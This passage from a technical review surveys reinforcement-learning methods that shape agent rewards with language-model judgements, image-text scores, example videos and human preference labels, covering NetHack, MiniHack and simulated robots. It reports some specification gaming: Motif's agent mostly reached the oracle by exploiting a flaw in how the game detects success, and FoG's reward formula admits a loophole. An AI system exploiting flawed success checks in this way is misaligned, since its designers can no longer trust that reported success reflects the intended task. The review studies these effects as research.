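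Here that comes to 0.81. The value is lowest, at $\log 2\approx 0.69$, when the two rewards are equal, so training on a tie draws them together. Without ties, the language model would have to pick a winner between two uninformative messages, and the network would learn from that arbitrary choice.

The reward network reads the message one character at a time, and it can score messages that the language model never compared. Once it is trained, the agent can train for billions of steps without calling the language model again. But the network's only input is the message, so killing a newt earns the same reward whether the player is healthy or about to die.

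### The threshold and the repeat counts

Klissarov and colleagues make two changes to the reward before the agent receives it. For a message $m$ that has now appeared $N(m)$ times in the episode, the intrinsic reward is

$$r_{\text{int}}(m)=\begin{cases} r(m)/N(m)^{3} & \text{if } r(m)\ge\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ is the median reward, so the less preferred half of the messages get zero reward. This removes a good deal of noise from mistaken answers but also discards some information. For example, kicking the player's own kitten produces one of the least preferred messages, but it gets the same zero reward as a message just below the median.

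Dividing by $N^3$ makes the reward for a repeated message shrink quickly. A message worth 1 the first time is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. Even if it were repeated forever, its total reward would only reach about 1.2. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the counts, the method failed. The language model favoured messages about armour and weapons, but the agent's set of actions did not let it use them, and it kept seeking them in endless loops.

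Motif is therefore partly a novelty method. The counts favour variety, and the language model's preferences determine which kinds of variety are rewarded. To test whether the learned reward mattered, Klissarov and colleagues replaced it with a value of 1 for every message, and the resulting agent was not competitive with Motif.

### Why judging can be easier than acting

Klissarov and colleagues designed Motif around the observation that evaluating is often easier than generating. To play NetHack, a language model would have to interpret a map drawn in symbols and choose the right key thousands of times in a row. Motif instead uses the model as a judge that compares two short English sentences like those in players' guides. The model can identify an open door as useful without working out which keys open it, and reinforcement learning finds those keys by trial and error.

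A language model's mistakes also matter less when it judges than when it acts, because one bad move can end a game of NetHack, while one bad judgment is a single example among 500,000. When Klissarov and colleagues had the language model choose the actions itself, it made no progress, though they acknowledge that much more work on the prompt might have improved this result.

Many of the preferred messages describe events that matter mainly for what they lead to, such as finding a hidden passage or moving a boulder out of the way. An agent trained on the score needs long experience to learn that doors lead to rooms and that rooms lead to gold. Motif rewards the agent as soon as it opens a door. In this respect its reward resembles a value function, which estimates future reward. The preferences were also generally biased towards longer messages, which was less useful.

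### Results in NetHack

An agent trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and one trained on both did better still. Novelty bonuses from three earlier methods did not significantly improve performance on the same task.

The agent trained on the score hurried down the dungeon, where reaching new levels earns points but also brings monsters it was too weak to fight. Motif's agent killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and survived longer. Every player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points. The score-trained agent killed its pet 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for Motif's agent, though the second figure varied widely between training runs.

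The score result needs some qualification, because information about the score entered Motif in two places. Agents that maximised the score collected the observations, and the prompt told the language model to prefer a higher score. When Klissarov and colleagues removed this instruction, Motif still performed well but clearly less well than before. They also removed observations from the highest-scoring episodes, or from both the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Performance fell only slightly until about 100,000 pairs of observations were left, and collapsed at a few tens of thousands.

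Motif also helped on tasks that give a reward only at the end. Agents that used the task reward alone, or with a novelty bonus called random network distillation, had a success rate of zero at reaching the third or fourth dungeon level. Motif made significant progress even without the task reward. On the easier task of reaching the second level, it learned faster than agents with the novelty bonus but reached a lower final success rate. It also found the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, in about 30% of attempts, mostly by exploiting a flaw in how the game detects success.

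When Klissarov and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the task of reaching the third level, larger models led to higher success rates.

### Steering by prompt

Changing the prompt changes the language model's preferences, and therefore the agent trained on them. Klissarov and colleagues wrote three variations of the prompt, each naming one aim and ruling out others. The Gold Collector was to maximise its gold without fighting or descending, the Descender was to go down as far as possible, and the Monster Slayer was to fight. They compared each agent with one trained using a prompt without hints.

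The Gold Collector gathered 106% more gold (95% confidence interval 64 to 157%). The Monster Slayer killed 150% more monsters (140 to 161%), and the Descender went down 17% more levels (9 to 26%). The Descender may have gained less because a single message reveals little about depth, and the reward network did not receive the dungeon level as input.

The rewards also changed in less obvious ways. The Gold Collector's reward rose for messages about doors, which might have gold behind them. The Monster Slayer's reward rose for the game's request to confirm an attack on the player's own dog. The default prompt had discouraged such attacks, but the new prompt called for combat without excluding pets.

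### MaestroMotif's five skills

Each of these prompts trains a separate agent that can do only one thing. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to a set of skills that one agent can combine. It formalises a skill as an option, a concept from 1990s reinforcement-learning research. An option has a start condition, which determines whether the skill may begin in a given state; a policy, which chooses the actions while it runs; and a stop condition, which determines when the skill ends.

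The researchers chose and described five skills:

- The Discoverer explores the current dungeon level, fights monsters and collects items.
- The Descender finds a staircase and goes down.
- The Ascender finds a staircase and goes up.
- The Merchant sells items to shopkeepers.
- The Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items carry a curse.

For each skill, MaestroMotif had Llama 3.1 70B compare pairs of observations according to the skill's description, then trained a reward function on the answers, as in Motif. Messages alone were not enough to tell the skills apart. A message about a staircase, for example, would suit the Descender and the Ascender equally well. The captions therefore also gave the player's dungeon level and experience level, and how these had changed over the last 100 steps. Without these statistics, performance fell to about 30% of its full value. Some of the observations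 came from recordings of human players, which also improved the results.

A larger version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, wrote Python code for the start and stop conditions from an English description. The code searches the symbols around the player for a shopkeeper (for the Merchant skill) or an altar (for the Worshipper skill). When it finds one, the current skill stops and the relevant one can begin.

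The same model wrote a program that decides which skill to run during training. The program alternates between exploring a level and moving to the next, first downwards and then back up, with interruptions for shops and altars. While a skill runs, its policy trains on its own reward. All five skills share one neural network, which receives the identity of the current skill as an extra input, as DIAYN's policy receives its skill code. When the researchers gave each skill its own output layer instead, performance collapsed. They suspect that the skills interfered with each other's training because some run far more often than others.

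After training, a user describes a task in English, and the language model writes a new program that selects among the trained skills, which receive no further training. The model also writes a test that simulates the program's choices, then uses the result to revise the program up to three times. Writing such a program takes less than a minute and costs a few cents.

### What the combined skills could do

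Klissarov and colleagues tested whether MaestroMotif could reach three places. The Gnomish Mines are a side branch whose entrance is between the second and fourth levels. Minetown is further down that branch. Delphi, the oracle's home, is between the fifth and ninth levels of the main dungeon.

| Destination | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained for each task | Llama choosing every action | Agent trained on task reward and score |
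|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The other learning methods had to train for several GPU-days on each task, whereas MaestroMotif reused the same skills for all of them. It also used shops and altars more effectively. On average, it learned the status of 1.60 items at altars, compared with 0.05 for Motif.

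Three composite tasks each required a sequence of achievements. In the first, the agent had to move between the first three levels until it had 20 gold pieces and had defeated 25 monsters, then try to quit the game. In the second, it had to reach experience level 4 before leaving the first dungeon level, then sell an item it had collected and survive another 300 steps. In the third, it had to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and only then go to Delphi. MaestroMotif succeeded in 24.8%, 7.1% and 7.9% of attempts, respectively. Motif, the language model acting directly, and an agent rewarded for similarity to the task description all scored 0% on all three tasks.

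People contributed a good deal to these programs. In the prompt for the last task, they explained how the two branches of the dungeon connect and supplied two routines for travelling between them. They also gave instructions to use the Discoverer in the Mines to find food and then head straight for Delphi.

Klissarov and colleagues checked whether this knowledge explained the results by putting all of it into the prompts for Motif and for the language model acting directly. On the three destinations, Motif's success rates were 9%, 1.7% and 0%, and the language model's were 0.3%, 0% and 0%. The extra information made almost no difference to either method, which is good evidence that MaestroMotif's advantage comes from dividing the problem into skills. With a single reward for a long task, one policy has to find the whole sequence of steps by trial and error, while a program can track the sequence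 with a few variables.

### Skills that teach one another

The skills had to be trained together. When Klissarov and colleagues ran only one skill per episode, most skills failed to maximise their own rewards. An agent that practises only the Worshipper skill must first find an altar, so it has to learn to explore and survive from a reward that concerns altars.

When the skills alternate within an episode, the Discoverer and the Descender take the agent to places with altars and shops. The Worshipper starts only when an altar is in view, so its training can focus on using the altar. The learning curves show the basic skills improving first and the more specialised ones later. Klissarov and colleagues call this an emergent curriculum, because nobody scheduled the order in which the skills would improve. However, a person made the alternation possible by describing to the language model how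 to interleave the skills. The program and the start and stop conditions also stayed fixed throughout training, regardless of how well each skill performed.

### Designing skills and discovering them

MaestroMotif's users name the behaviours they want, and the system works out how to perform them. Klissarov and colleagues call this skill design. DIAYN and METRA have to find the behaviours themselves, which is skill discovery. LGSD falls between the two, because its prompt specifies what should vary, such as the position of a cube, and the method finds skills that vary it.

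MaestroMotif learns one skill from each of five descriptions, so adding a sixth skill would require another description and more training. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may not be solvable by combining the existing skills, and advise designers to think ahead about what the agent will need to do.

Using Motif with a steering prompt is also skill design, with each agent trained for one named behaviour. With the default prompt, it is neither design nor discovery in this sense. The agent learned on its own to gain experience before descending, but that strategy is part of a single policy, so a user cannot call it up separately. A single preference reward also gives an agent no reason to learn two different behaviours when one yields more reward, so discovery requires an additional incentive for diversity.

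### Labelling experience as it arrives

Motif needs a store of varied observations, but collecting them in a difficult game usually takes a reward that already works, and finding such a reward was the original problem. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) point out that Motif used the game score to collect its observations, even for tasks that were supposed to offer almost no reward, and that the collection took an extra billion steps.

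The ONI system labels the agent's own experience during training. The agent plays 480 games in parallel at a total of roughly 30,000 steps per second, far too fast for a language model to keep up. ONI therefore runs the language model on a separate machine, and the agent never waits for it. New captions go into a queue, the model labels the most recent ones, and the reward function changes whenever labels come back. In a run of two billion steps, which took about 20 hours, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters labelled some 810,000 captions, or about 0.04% of the number of steps.

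Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of turning the language model's answers into a reward. The simplest stores a yes-or-no label for whether each caption indicates progress, and gives unlabelled captions a reward of zero. The second trains a classifier on these labels so it can label new captions too. The third compares pairs of captions, as Motif does. All three divide the reward by the cube of the repeat count.

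ONI's classifier matched Motif on three of four NetHack tasks and came close on the fourth. When agents trained without any task reward, it did better than Motif on three of four measures of progress. This largely answers the objection that Motif depended on the game score to gather its data, although ONI's prompt still told the language model to prefer higher scores.

Pairwise comparison brought no significant gain over yes-or-no labels, even though it can express how much better one event is than another. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the tasks cover only the early game, where few distinct messages appear. Using the stored labels alone worked nearly as well as using the classifier. With only 1% of the labels, however, that approach did much worse, while the classifier still performed well because it could generalise from the labels it had.

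The pairwise version's success also depended on which captions the language model compared. It learned when ONI sampled captions as often as they occurred in play, but failed when each distinct caption had an equal chance of being sampled. The likely reason is that equal sampling rarely selected the empty message, by far the most common one in play, from among about 70,000 others, so the comparisons gave the reward function little information about the situation the agent was in most of the time.

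Two further results suggest that the judge needs only modest ability in the early game. Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference on the score and oracle tasks, whereas size had a clear effect with Llama 2. They also tested a method with no language model, which compares the words in a message with the words in a description of the goal. It performed nearly as well as ONI and Motif on the main tasks when it included the repeat counts, but without them it never succeeded on any of the three tasks tested.

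Word similarity failed when the goals became more complex. Zheng and colleagues trained some agents to collect gold without killing monsters, and others to kill monsters without collecting gold. The two descriptions contain much the same words, and the agents trained with word similarity behaved almost identically. ONI's agents pursued different goals as intended. The comparison favours ONI somewhat, because its prompt included worked examples with the correct labels for each goal, whereas the word-similarity method received only the description.

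ONI does not need a fixed dataset, but it still needs captions. Like Motif, it trains one policy for each prompt, so it does not discover a set of skills.

### Comparing pictures

Robots don't produce text messages describing what they have just done, so Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) used images in *SENSEI*. They showed GPT-4 pairs of images and asked which was more interesting. They then trained a reward network on the answers with the same kind of preference loss as in Motif, but with an image as input.

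SENSEI also uses a fixed dataset, but collects it with an agent that explores using Plan2Explore, a method that directs the agent to situations its own model of the environment cannot yet predict. GPT-4 then compares images from that exploration before the main training starts. For the robot experiments, it compared 200,000 pairs from two camera angles, which cost roughly $1,200 at the prices given in the paper. Sancaktar and colleagues kept only the pairs for which GPT-4 gave the same answer for both angles, about 70%.

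The agent also learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. SENSEI trains this model to predict the interestingness reward as well, so the agent can judge imagined situations without producing an image of them. Its exploration reward combines two terms:

$$r_{\text{expl}}=\alpha\, r_{\text{sem}}+\beta\, r_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{sem}}$ is the predicted interestingness, and $r_{\text{dis}}$ measures how much several copies of the prediction network disagree about what will happen next. The weights depend on the agent's current state. In the main robot experiments, the agent pursued only interestingness while its state ranked below the top quarter for interestingness. Once it reached the top quarter, the weight on interestingness fell to 0.1 and the weight on disagreement rose from 0 to 1. The agent therefore moves to an interesting situation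 and then tries things whose outcome is uncertain.

The disagreement term proved necessary. In MiniHack, a toolkit for building small tasks out of NetHack, one task was to find a key and use it to open a chest. An agent trained on interestingness alone often picked up the key and reached the chest, but then stayed there, because standing beside the chest with the key already counted as interesting and opening it would have ended the episode. An agent trained on both terms opened the chest more often than this agent or Plan2Explore.

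On a simulated desk with a drawer, buttons, blocks and a ball, a robot arm trained with SENSEI interacted more with most objects than one trained with Plan2Explore, which mainly stretched. Each method had only three training runs in this environment. In MiniHack, Sancaktar and colleagues also reused the world models to train agents on the tasks. Agents that started from SENSEI's model learned faster than those that started from Plan2Explore's model or from scratch.

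The prompt for the desk listed what counted as interesting, such as holding an object or opening the drawer. In a variant, GPT-4 first described the scene from a picture and suggested interesting behaviours itself. The arm then interacted with the objects about as often as with the original prompt. Sancaktar and colleagues conclude that no outside knowledge of the environment is necessary. However, they had selected the desk image pairs with a hand-written rule for interesting states, to ensure a contrast within each pair. Some human knowledge therefore probably entered through the data.

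When the hand-written rule also replaced GPT-4 as the judge, the arm interacted with objects more often, which suggests that GPT-4's answers were noisy. The initial exploration also affected which objects the agent played with. The arm's stretching under Plan2Explore had often moved a sliding cabinet and a block, and an agent trained on those images with the rule as judge concentrated on the same two objects. Images from a richer exploration method led to more varied play. Sancaktar and colleagues propose repeating the comparisons on images from SENSEI's own exploration, which could gradually extend the range of behaviours.

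SENSEI works without a list of skills, so in that respect it is closer to discovery than MaestroMotif is. But it produces only one exploration policy and a world model. A user who wants the drawer open cannot request that behaviour and has to train a new policy for it, using the world model to speed up training.

### When the judge does not know the goal

Motif's judge could identify the game even when the prompt gave no hints about how to play. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) used a version of Motif as a baseline in two kinds of grid world, where identifying the game did not help. In one of them, BabyAI, an agent in small rooms receives missions such as picking up a particular key or going to a particular ball. Dai and colleagues hid the mission from the language model because they wanted knowledge that would carry over to other missions.

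The reward network predicted the language model's preferences on unseen pairs with 50.2% accuracy, no better than chance. In one comparison, the agent faced the same objects and either did nothing or tried to pick up the object in front of it. The language model preferred doing nothing, on the grounds that picking things up was unnecessary for a task of going somewhere, but it had invented that task. If the mission had been to pick up the object, the answer would have been wrong. In 78.8% of its replies, the model referred to a goal or mission that it had no access to.

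Dai and colleagues argue that in such a setting, behaviour is better or worse only relative to a goal, and the judge does not have one. In NetHack, by contrast, gaining a level or finding a passage helps with almost any goal a player might have. SENSEI's results fit this explanation, since handling objects is useful for most tasks a robot might do at a desk.

The experiment does not rule out other explanations. Dai and colleagues collected only 5,000 comparisons for each environment, while Motif's performance in NetHack collapsed even with a few tens of thousands. Their captions also listed the visible objects and the agent's next action, whereas NetHack's messages mostly report what has just happened. A caption that reported the result of picking up the key might have given the language model more to judge.

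## Keeping unwanted behaviour out of the skill set

Motif's preference reward trains a single policy. METRA learns many skills, but some involve rolling on the floor. FoG (Foundation model Guided skill discovery), by Yang and colleagues, uses a score that distinguishes wanted from unwanted states to make METRA's skills more acceptable.

### From a description to a score

The score function $f$ takes a state and returns a number between 0 and 1. In nearly all the experiments it has only two values: 1 for a wanted state and a constant $\alpha$ for an unwanted one, with $0\le\alpha<1$. FoG multiplies METRA's reward by this score:

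$$r = f(s')\, r_{\text{skill}},\qquad r_{\text{skill}} = (\phi(s')-\phi(s))\cdot z.$$

The score depends on $s'$, the state a step leads to, so leaving an unwanted state for a wanted one earns the full reward. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would make FoG equivalent to METRA. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0 in their main experiments.

If the agent receives exact measurements of its body, ChatGPT or Claude writes $f$ as a short Python function before training starts. For the cheetah, the language model received a description of the task, state variables and actions, with an instruction to write a function that checks whether the robot has flipped over. It picked the variable for the body's angle and set the threshold at 90 degrees. Training then runs this code without calling the model again.

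If the agent sees only camera images, FoG uses the image-and-text model CLIP. The user writes one description of wanted behaviour and one of unwanted behaviour, such as "The simulated two-leg robot stands normally" and "The simulated two-leg robot flips over". With $E_s$ for the embedding of the current image and $E_+$ and $E_-$ for those of the two descriptions, the score is

$$f(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(E_s,E_+)>\cos(E_s,E_-),\\ \alpha & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

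Similarities of 0.26 and 0.24 therefore give a score of 1, as do similarities of 0.9 and 0.1. To save time, FoG embeds only every second image and reuses each score for the next image. Training still takes about 1.5 times as long as with METRA.

### A zero score is not a punishment

METRA's reward is positive when a step moves $\phi$ in the direction of the code and negative when it moves $\phi$ the other way. The score affects both cases. For steps that change $\phi$ by 1, the rewards are as follows, with a fixed penalty of 1.5 for unwanted states as a comparison:

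| Step | METRA | FoG, $\alpha=0$ | FoG, $\alpha=0.5$ | METRA minus a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the code, into a wanted state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With the code, into an unwanted state | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Against the code, into a wanted state | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Against the code, into an unwanted state | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

With $\alpha=0$, a cheetah that moves forward upside down gets zero reward. An agent that already knows how to run will avoid this, because the same step on its feet would give a reward of 1. But a cheetah that slides backwards gets zero if it is upside down and $-1$ if it is on its feet, so the unwanted state gets the higher reward. An agent that has not yet learned to move in the right direction gets no more reward for standing still on its feet than for lying on its back.

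This also creates a loophole. METRA's rewards add up to the net change in $\phi$ along the code, so ten steps forward and ten steps back give a total reward of 0. Under FoG with $\alpha=0$, an agent could take ten steps forward upright for a reward of 10, return upside down for a reward of 0, and start again. This follows from the formula, but no such behaviour was reported in the experiments. For a cheetah, turning over twice per lap is probably harder than continuing to run forward.

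Raising $\alpha$ restores part of the penalty for going backwards, but it also rewards the agent for moving forward in unwanted states. On the cheetah, values of 0.5 and 0.8 led to more flips than 0. The Quadruped, however, flipped in less than 20% of cases with $\alpha=0$ but hardly left its starting point, whereas with $\alpha=0.1$ it stopped flipping and explored much further. This is probably because the robot often tips over early in training, and if every step in that position gets zero reward, the agent gets no information about which movements take it anywhere.

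A negative score would cause a worse problem, because multiplying it by a negative reward gives a positive one. The agent would earn reward for moving backwards while upside down. One of the hand-written scores in these experiments, a running reward minus a flipping reward, can be negative unless the designer clips it at zero.

Yang and colleagues also describe $f$ as a distance in METRA's objective, with the limit $\|\phi(s')-\phi(s)\|\le f(s')$ on each step. Their derivation rescales $\phi(s)$ to $f(s)\phi(s)$. This gives the same reward as multiplying by $f$ only if both states of a step have the same score, and it can't be reversed where $f$ is zero, because that would require dividing by $f$. The two versions therefore differ at the boundary between wanted and unwanted states. The sums in the table apply to the multiplied reward.

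### Flips, forbidden ground and twisted poses

Yang and colleagues compared FoG with six baselines: METRA, LSD, METRA with a hand-written score, an agent trained on the scores alone, and two versions of DoDont, which learns from example videos. They trained every method three times with different random seeds.

In the image-based Cheetah environment, METRA's robot flipped in over 70% of episodes. FoG's robot flipped least often and covered about as much ground as METRA's. LSD and the agent trained on scores alone also flipped rarely, but only because they barely moved. The hand-written score, which rewarded running and penalised flipping, did poorly here.

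Hand-written scores kept robots out of forbidden areas better than FoG did. The forbidden area was the right-hand side for Cheetah and the bottom left for Quadruped, and methods were compared on the safe area covered minus the forbidden area covered. METRA with a hand-written score of 1 for safe ground and 0 for forbidden ground came first on both robots. Robots trained with FoG clearly stayed more on the safe side, but avoided the forbidden area less strictly.

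The image-and-text model, CLIP, contributes little to this task. CLIP has no information about which part of a floor is out of bounds, so the researchers expressed the rule through the floor's colours, with descriptions such as "The underneath plane is Green-Blue". CLIP then only had to recognise the colours. Comparing a coordinate with a threshold does the same job without errors.

The humanoid robot is a better test of what CLIP adds, because a formula for a "twisted" body is hard to write. Yang and colleagues described the wanted posture as twisted and the unwanted one as stretched. They then showed ten people pairs of videos, one from FoG and one from METRA, and asked which robot looked more twisted. The participants chose FoG's video 90% of the time, and FoG's skills still moved the robot in different directions. In a second test, the wanted posture was running, and a string held the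 humanoid upright because no skill-discovery method had taught it to stand from images. People chose FoG's video 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These ratings are useful evidence because they come from people instead of the model that supplied the reward. They show that what CLIP scores as "twisted" roughly matches what people would call twisted. But METRA received no description, so the test does not show whether another kind of guidance would have worked as well.

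FoG performed poorly with two instructions at once. When Yang and colleagues asked the cheetah to stay on its feet and keep away from the right-hand side, it stopped flipping but did not follow the second instruction. A state had to pass both comparisons to score 1, which they suggest restricted exploration too much. In a simulated kitchen, descriptions such as "robotic arm is stretched" shifted the arm's movements towards different areas, but the researchers found no way to use these skills for kitchen tasks.

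### Why the score does not work alone

The agent trained only on CLIP's scores ended up holding static poses. The cheetah was supposed to match the description of a robot "running normally", but CLIP judges single images, so holding a running pose could score as well as running. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in the scores, which followed the right trend overall on recorded episodes but fluctuated a good deal from one image to the next.

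Noise in the score matters less when the score only multiplies another reward. When the researchers reversed some of the scores at random during training, the robot flipped over more often, but the area it covered hardly changed, even when each score had a 50% chance of being reversed and so carried no information. METRA's reward kept the robot moving, and the score only influenced how it moved.

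The test of scores alone has a weakness, however. It did not use the two-valued score but a graded one,

$$f(s)=\frac{e^{\cos(E_s,E_+)}}{e^{\cos(E_s,E_+)}+e^{\cos(E_s,E_-)}}.$$

This formula gives good and bad states almost the same reward. An image that is more similar to the wanted description by 0.1 scores 0.525, and one that is more similar to the unwanted description by the same amount scores 0.475. The graded score also worked badly as a multiplier in FoG, so an agent trained on the two-valued score alone might have done better than this baseline.

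### Videos of what to do and what to avoid

DoDont, which came before FoG, also multiplies METRA's reward by a score, but it learns the score from example videos. For most tasks, *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used four videos of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted behaviour. A classifier trained on pairs of neighbouring frames estimates the probability that a pair came from a "do" video, and DoDont multiplies the reward by that probability. Because the classifier sees two frames, it can judge movement as well as posture.

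The Quadruped robot learned to run upright when given videos of running as "do" examples and videos of random movement as "don't" examples, while a robot trained with METRA mostly rolled. The videos showed running in only a few directions, but the robot learned to run in all directions, so it wasn't just copying them. Even one video of each kind was enough for it to learn to run. These results come from four random seeds.

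Kim and colleagues also tried adding the classifier's output to METRA's reward instead of multiplying the two. None of the additive versions they tested did as well, although they note that one with a carefully tuned weight might have. Training without the "don't" videos also failed to produce the wanted behaviour efficiently.

As in the FoG experiments, a hand-written score did best at avoiding forbidden areas but failed at making the cheetah run without flipping. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to interference between the two terms. The cheetah's body rotates as it runs, which sometimes triggers the penalty for flipping, so the agent loses reward for behaviour the other term encourages.

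In Yang and colleagues' comparison, DoDont's cheetah flipped in more than 35% of episodes. The classifier had learned to tell good behaviour from bad by the floor colours, which METRA's agent needs to infer its location. There were only eight videos, and the good and bad examples happened to differ in floor colour as well as posture. Colour was easier to learn, so the classifier gave flipped robots high scores when the floor colour matched the good examples.

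This comparison is somewhat unfair to DoDont. Yang and colleagues say that the original experiments avoided the problem by giving the classifier images with an uncoloured floor and the agent exact measurements. Their own experiments used coloured images for both, so that every method would work from the same input. Their result shows that DoDont is fragile when it has only images, but it is not a failed replication of the original experiments.

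DoDont's main drawback is that its videos must show the same robot in the same environment, which Kim and colleagues name as a limitation. To film a simulated quadruped running, someone must already have an agent that can run. Yang and colleagues had the same difficulty and took DoDont's videos from agents they had trained with FoG. In a further variant, CLIP sorted the frames of these videos into good and bad. About 30% of its labels were wrong, and the cheetah trained with them flipped in 50% of episodes.

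### Comparing clips while the agent learns

A person can give feedback on what the agent is actually doing, whereas videos and descriptions are fixed before training. In *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023) collected comparisons between pairs of short clips and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to them, as Motif does with messages. They rescaled this reward to between 0 and 1 and defined the preferred region as all states with a reward of at least $\beta$. Their method, CDP, searches for diverse skills only in that region.

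The threshold $\beta$ controls how much diversity remains. With a low $\beta$, a cheetah that was supposed to run backwards learned skills that covered only short distances, while a high $\beta$ produced skills that covered long distances but were very similar. Speed varied most between skills at $\beta=0.5$.

CDP also uses the reward network to measure diversity. When the method measured diversity across the cheetah's full list of joint positions and speeds, it found skills that were irrelevant to running backwards. When it used the last hidden layer of the reward network instead, the cheetah ran backwards at a range of speeds, much as it did when the researchers specified speed by hand. The comparisons had taught the network which features mattered to the evaluator, which in these experiments was a program that answered according to a known reward function.

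Restricting the places a skill can end up does not restrict how it gets there. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, observed that CDP's agent reached some safe destinations by crossing hazardous areas. Their newer method, HaSD, therefore applies the preference reward at every step. It adds this reward to LSD's diversity reward:

$$r = r_{\text{skill}} + w\, r_{\text{pref}}.$$

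The paper calls the weight $\alpha$, but this report writes it as $w$ because FoG's $\alpha$ has a different role. A larger $w$ gives skills that suit people better, and a smaller $w$ gives more varied ones. Suppose a step across a hazard earns 1 for diversity and −1 from the preference reward. With $w=0.2$ the total is 0.8, so crossing is still rewarded, and with $w=2$ the total is −1. Unlike FoG's zero score, an additive reward can penalise a behaviour, but only if $w$ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the diversity reward.

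The right weight is hard to know in advance, and each new attempt would need more human feedback. An extended version of HaSD gives the policy the weight as an extra input and trains with several values from 0 to 1, so the user can choose the weight after training. The policy worked with intermediate values not used in training, such as 0.4, but not with values outside the training range.

The sign of the weight matters even more than its size. Hussonnois and colleagues warn that a negative weight leads to skills contrary to human values, and they recommend keeping it positive. With a negative weight, the learned reward function encourages the behaviour people dislike. In the example above, a weight of −0.2 would raise the reward for crossing the hazard to 1.2, more than the agent gets for diversity alone.

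FoG has no such weight, but swapping its two descriptions would have the same effect. The Python function for the cheetah shows how easily this could happen. It returned 1 when the robot was flipped, because the prompt had asked it to check for flipping. Someone had to reverse the output before using it as a score, or the cheetah would have earned reward only while upside down.

HaSD needed a fair amount of feedback. In a flat navigation world with four hazardous areas, the standard set-up used ten rounds of 128 comparisons. With only 40 comparisons in total, its skills were no better aligned than LSD's. A program made most of the comparisons, but in one test the researchers made 1,400 themselves in an hour. They trained a reward function on these comparisons and used it in place of a person during training, with results close to those from the program.

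HaSD's alignment also depended less on the underlying discovery method than one might hope for a combined objective. In a room with hazards, LSD failed to learn relevant skills for a simulated car, a robot dog and an ant, so HaSD relied mostly on its preference reward and had little diversity to align. In a room with a box, HaSD pushed the box over a larger area than LSD did with all five robots tested.

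### Naming behaviours instead of ranking them

Comparisons show which clip is better but not what kind of behaviour it contains, so an agent could satisfy them by learning many versions of one approved skill. Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery (SRSD), introduced by Hussonnois and colleagues in 2026, instead uses human labels such as "running" or "irrelevant". Part of each skill's code specifies one of the named types, and the agent earns reward when a trained classifier recognises that type in its behaviour. Every type gets an equal share of the codes, which keeps the easiest one from crowding out the others.

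The paper includes a proof that labels remain informative as the number of types grows, while comparisons become less so. Suppose that half of all clips are irrelevant and the rest divide equally among four relevant types. A label then gives information about a relevant type with probability 0.5. A comparison about one chosen type is useful only if one clip shows that type and the other does not. The first clip shows it with probability $0.5/4 = 0.125$ and the second does not with probability 0.875, which gives 0.11 for the pair. With 16 types, this falls to 0.03, while the figure for labels is still 0.5. Counting the two clips in either order would double the comparison figures but not change the trend.

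Results in the navigation world were consistent with this. The agent had to learn to reach 2 to 16 sectors of a circular room. HaSD's coverage worsened noticeably once there were four or more sectors, while SRSD still covered them fairly evenly.

Most of the experiments used 1,400 labels from a program. With only 40 labels, SRSD's skills did better, before any fine-tuning, than those of ComSD, the unguided method it builds on. When SRSD picked clips to label at random, only 2% of the labels on one robot were for a relevant behaviour, because the agent rarely did anything relevant. SRSD therefore uses its own classifier to find clips likely to show relevant behaviour, which raised the share above half on every robot.

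The researchers also labelled 400 clips themselves for a navigation task with four types, which took about 20 minutes. The resulting skills looked much like those learned from simulated labels, even though the human and simulated labels differed on 30% of clips. Some of these differences came from paths that ended just outside the target area, which the labelling program rejected but people often accepted. Labelling took about three seconds per clip, no faster than comparing clips, so it saves effort because each label gives more information.

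SRSD's cheetah learned to run forwards and to do backflips, because backflips were on the list of relevant behaviours. In the FoG and DoDont experiments, flipping was the behaviour to eliminate, so whether a behaviour is unwanted cannot be determined from the robot alone. SRSD can learn only behaviours that its labellers find meaningful. Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge this restriction but consider it desirable when the aim is aligned behaviour.

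### Learning what a crowd agrees on

All these methods treat human judgement as if it came from one person. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, start from the preferences of many people who want different things but object to the same dangers. For example, some might want a robot to run fast and others slowly, while all want it to stay out of a restricted zone.

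Lin and Brown's method builds skills from existing data rather than discovering them from scratch, using comparisons from each user and the stored behaviour of agents they had trained beforehand, some with a safety reward and some without. A network summarises each user's comparisons as a short vector, and a policy learns to behave as a user with that vector would prefer, so each vector acts as the code for a skill. For a new task, a controller chooses among these skills to maximise only the task reward, which contains no information about safety. If every available skill avoids the restricted zone, the controller has little opportunity to enter it.

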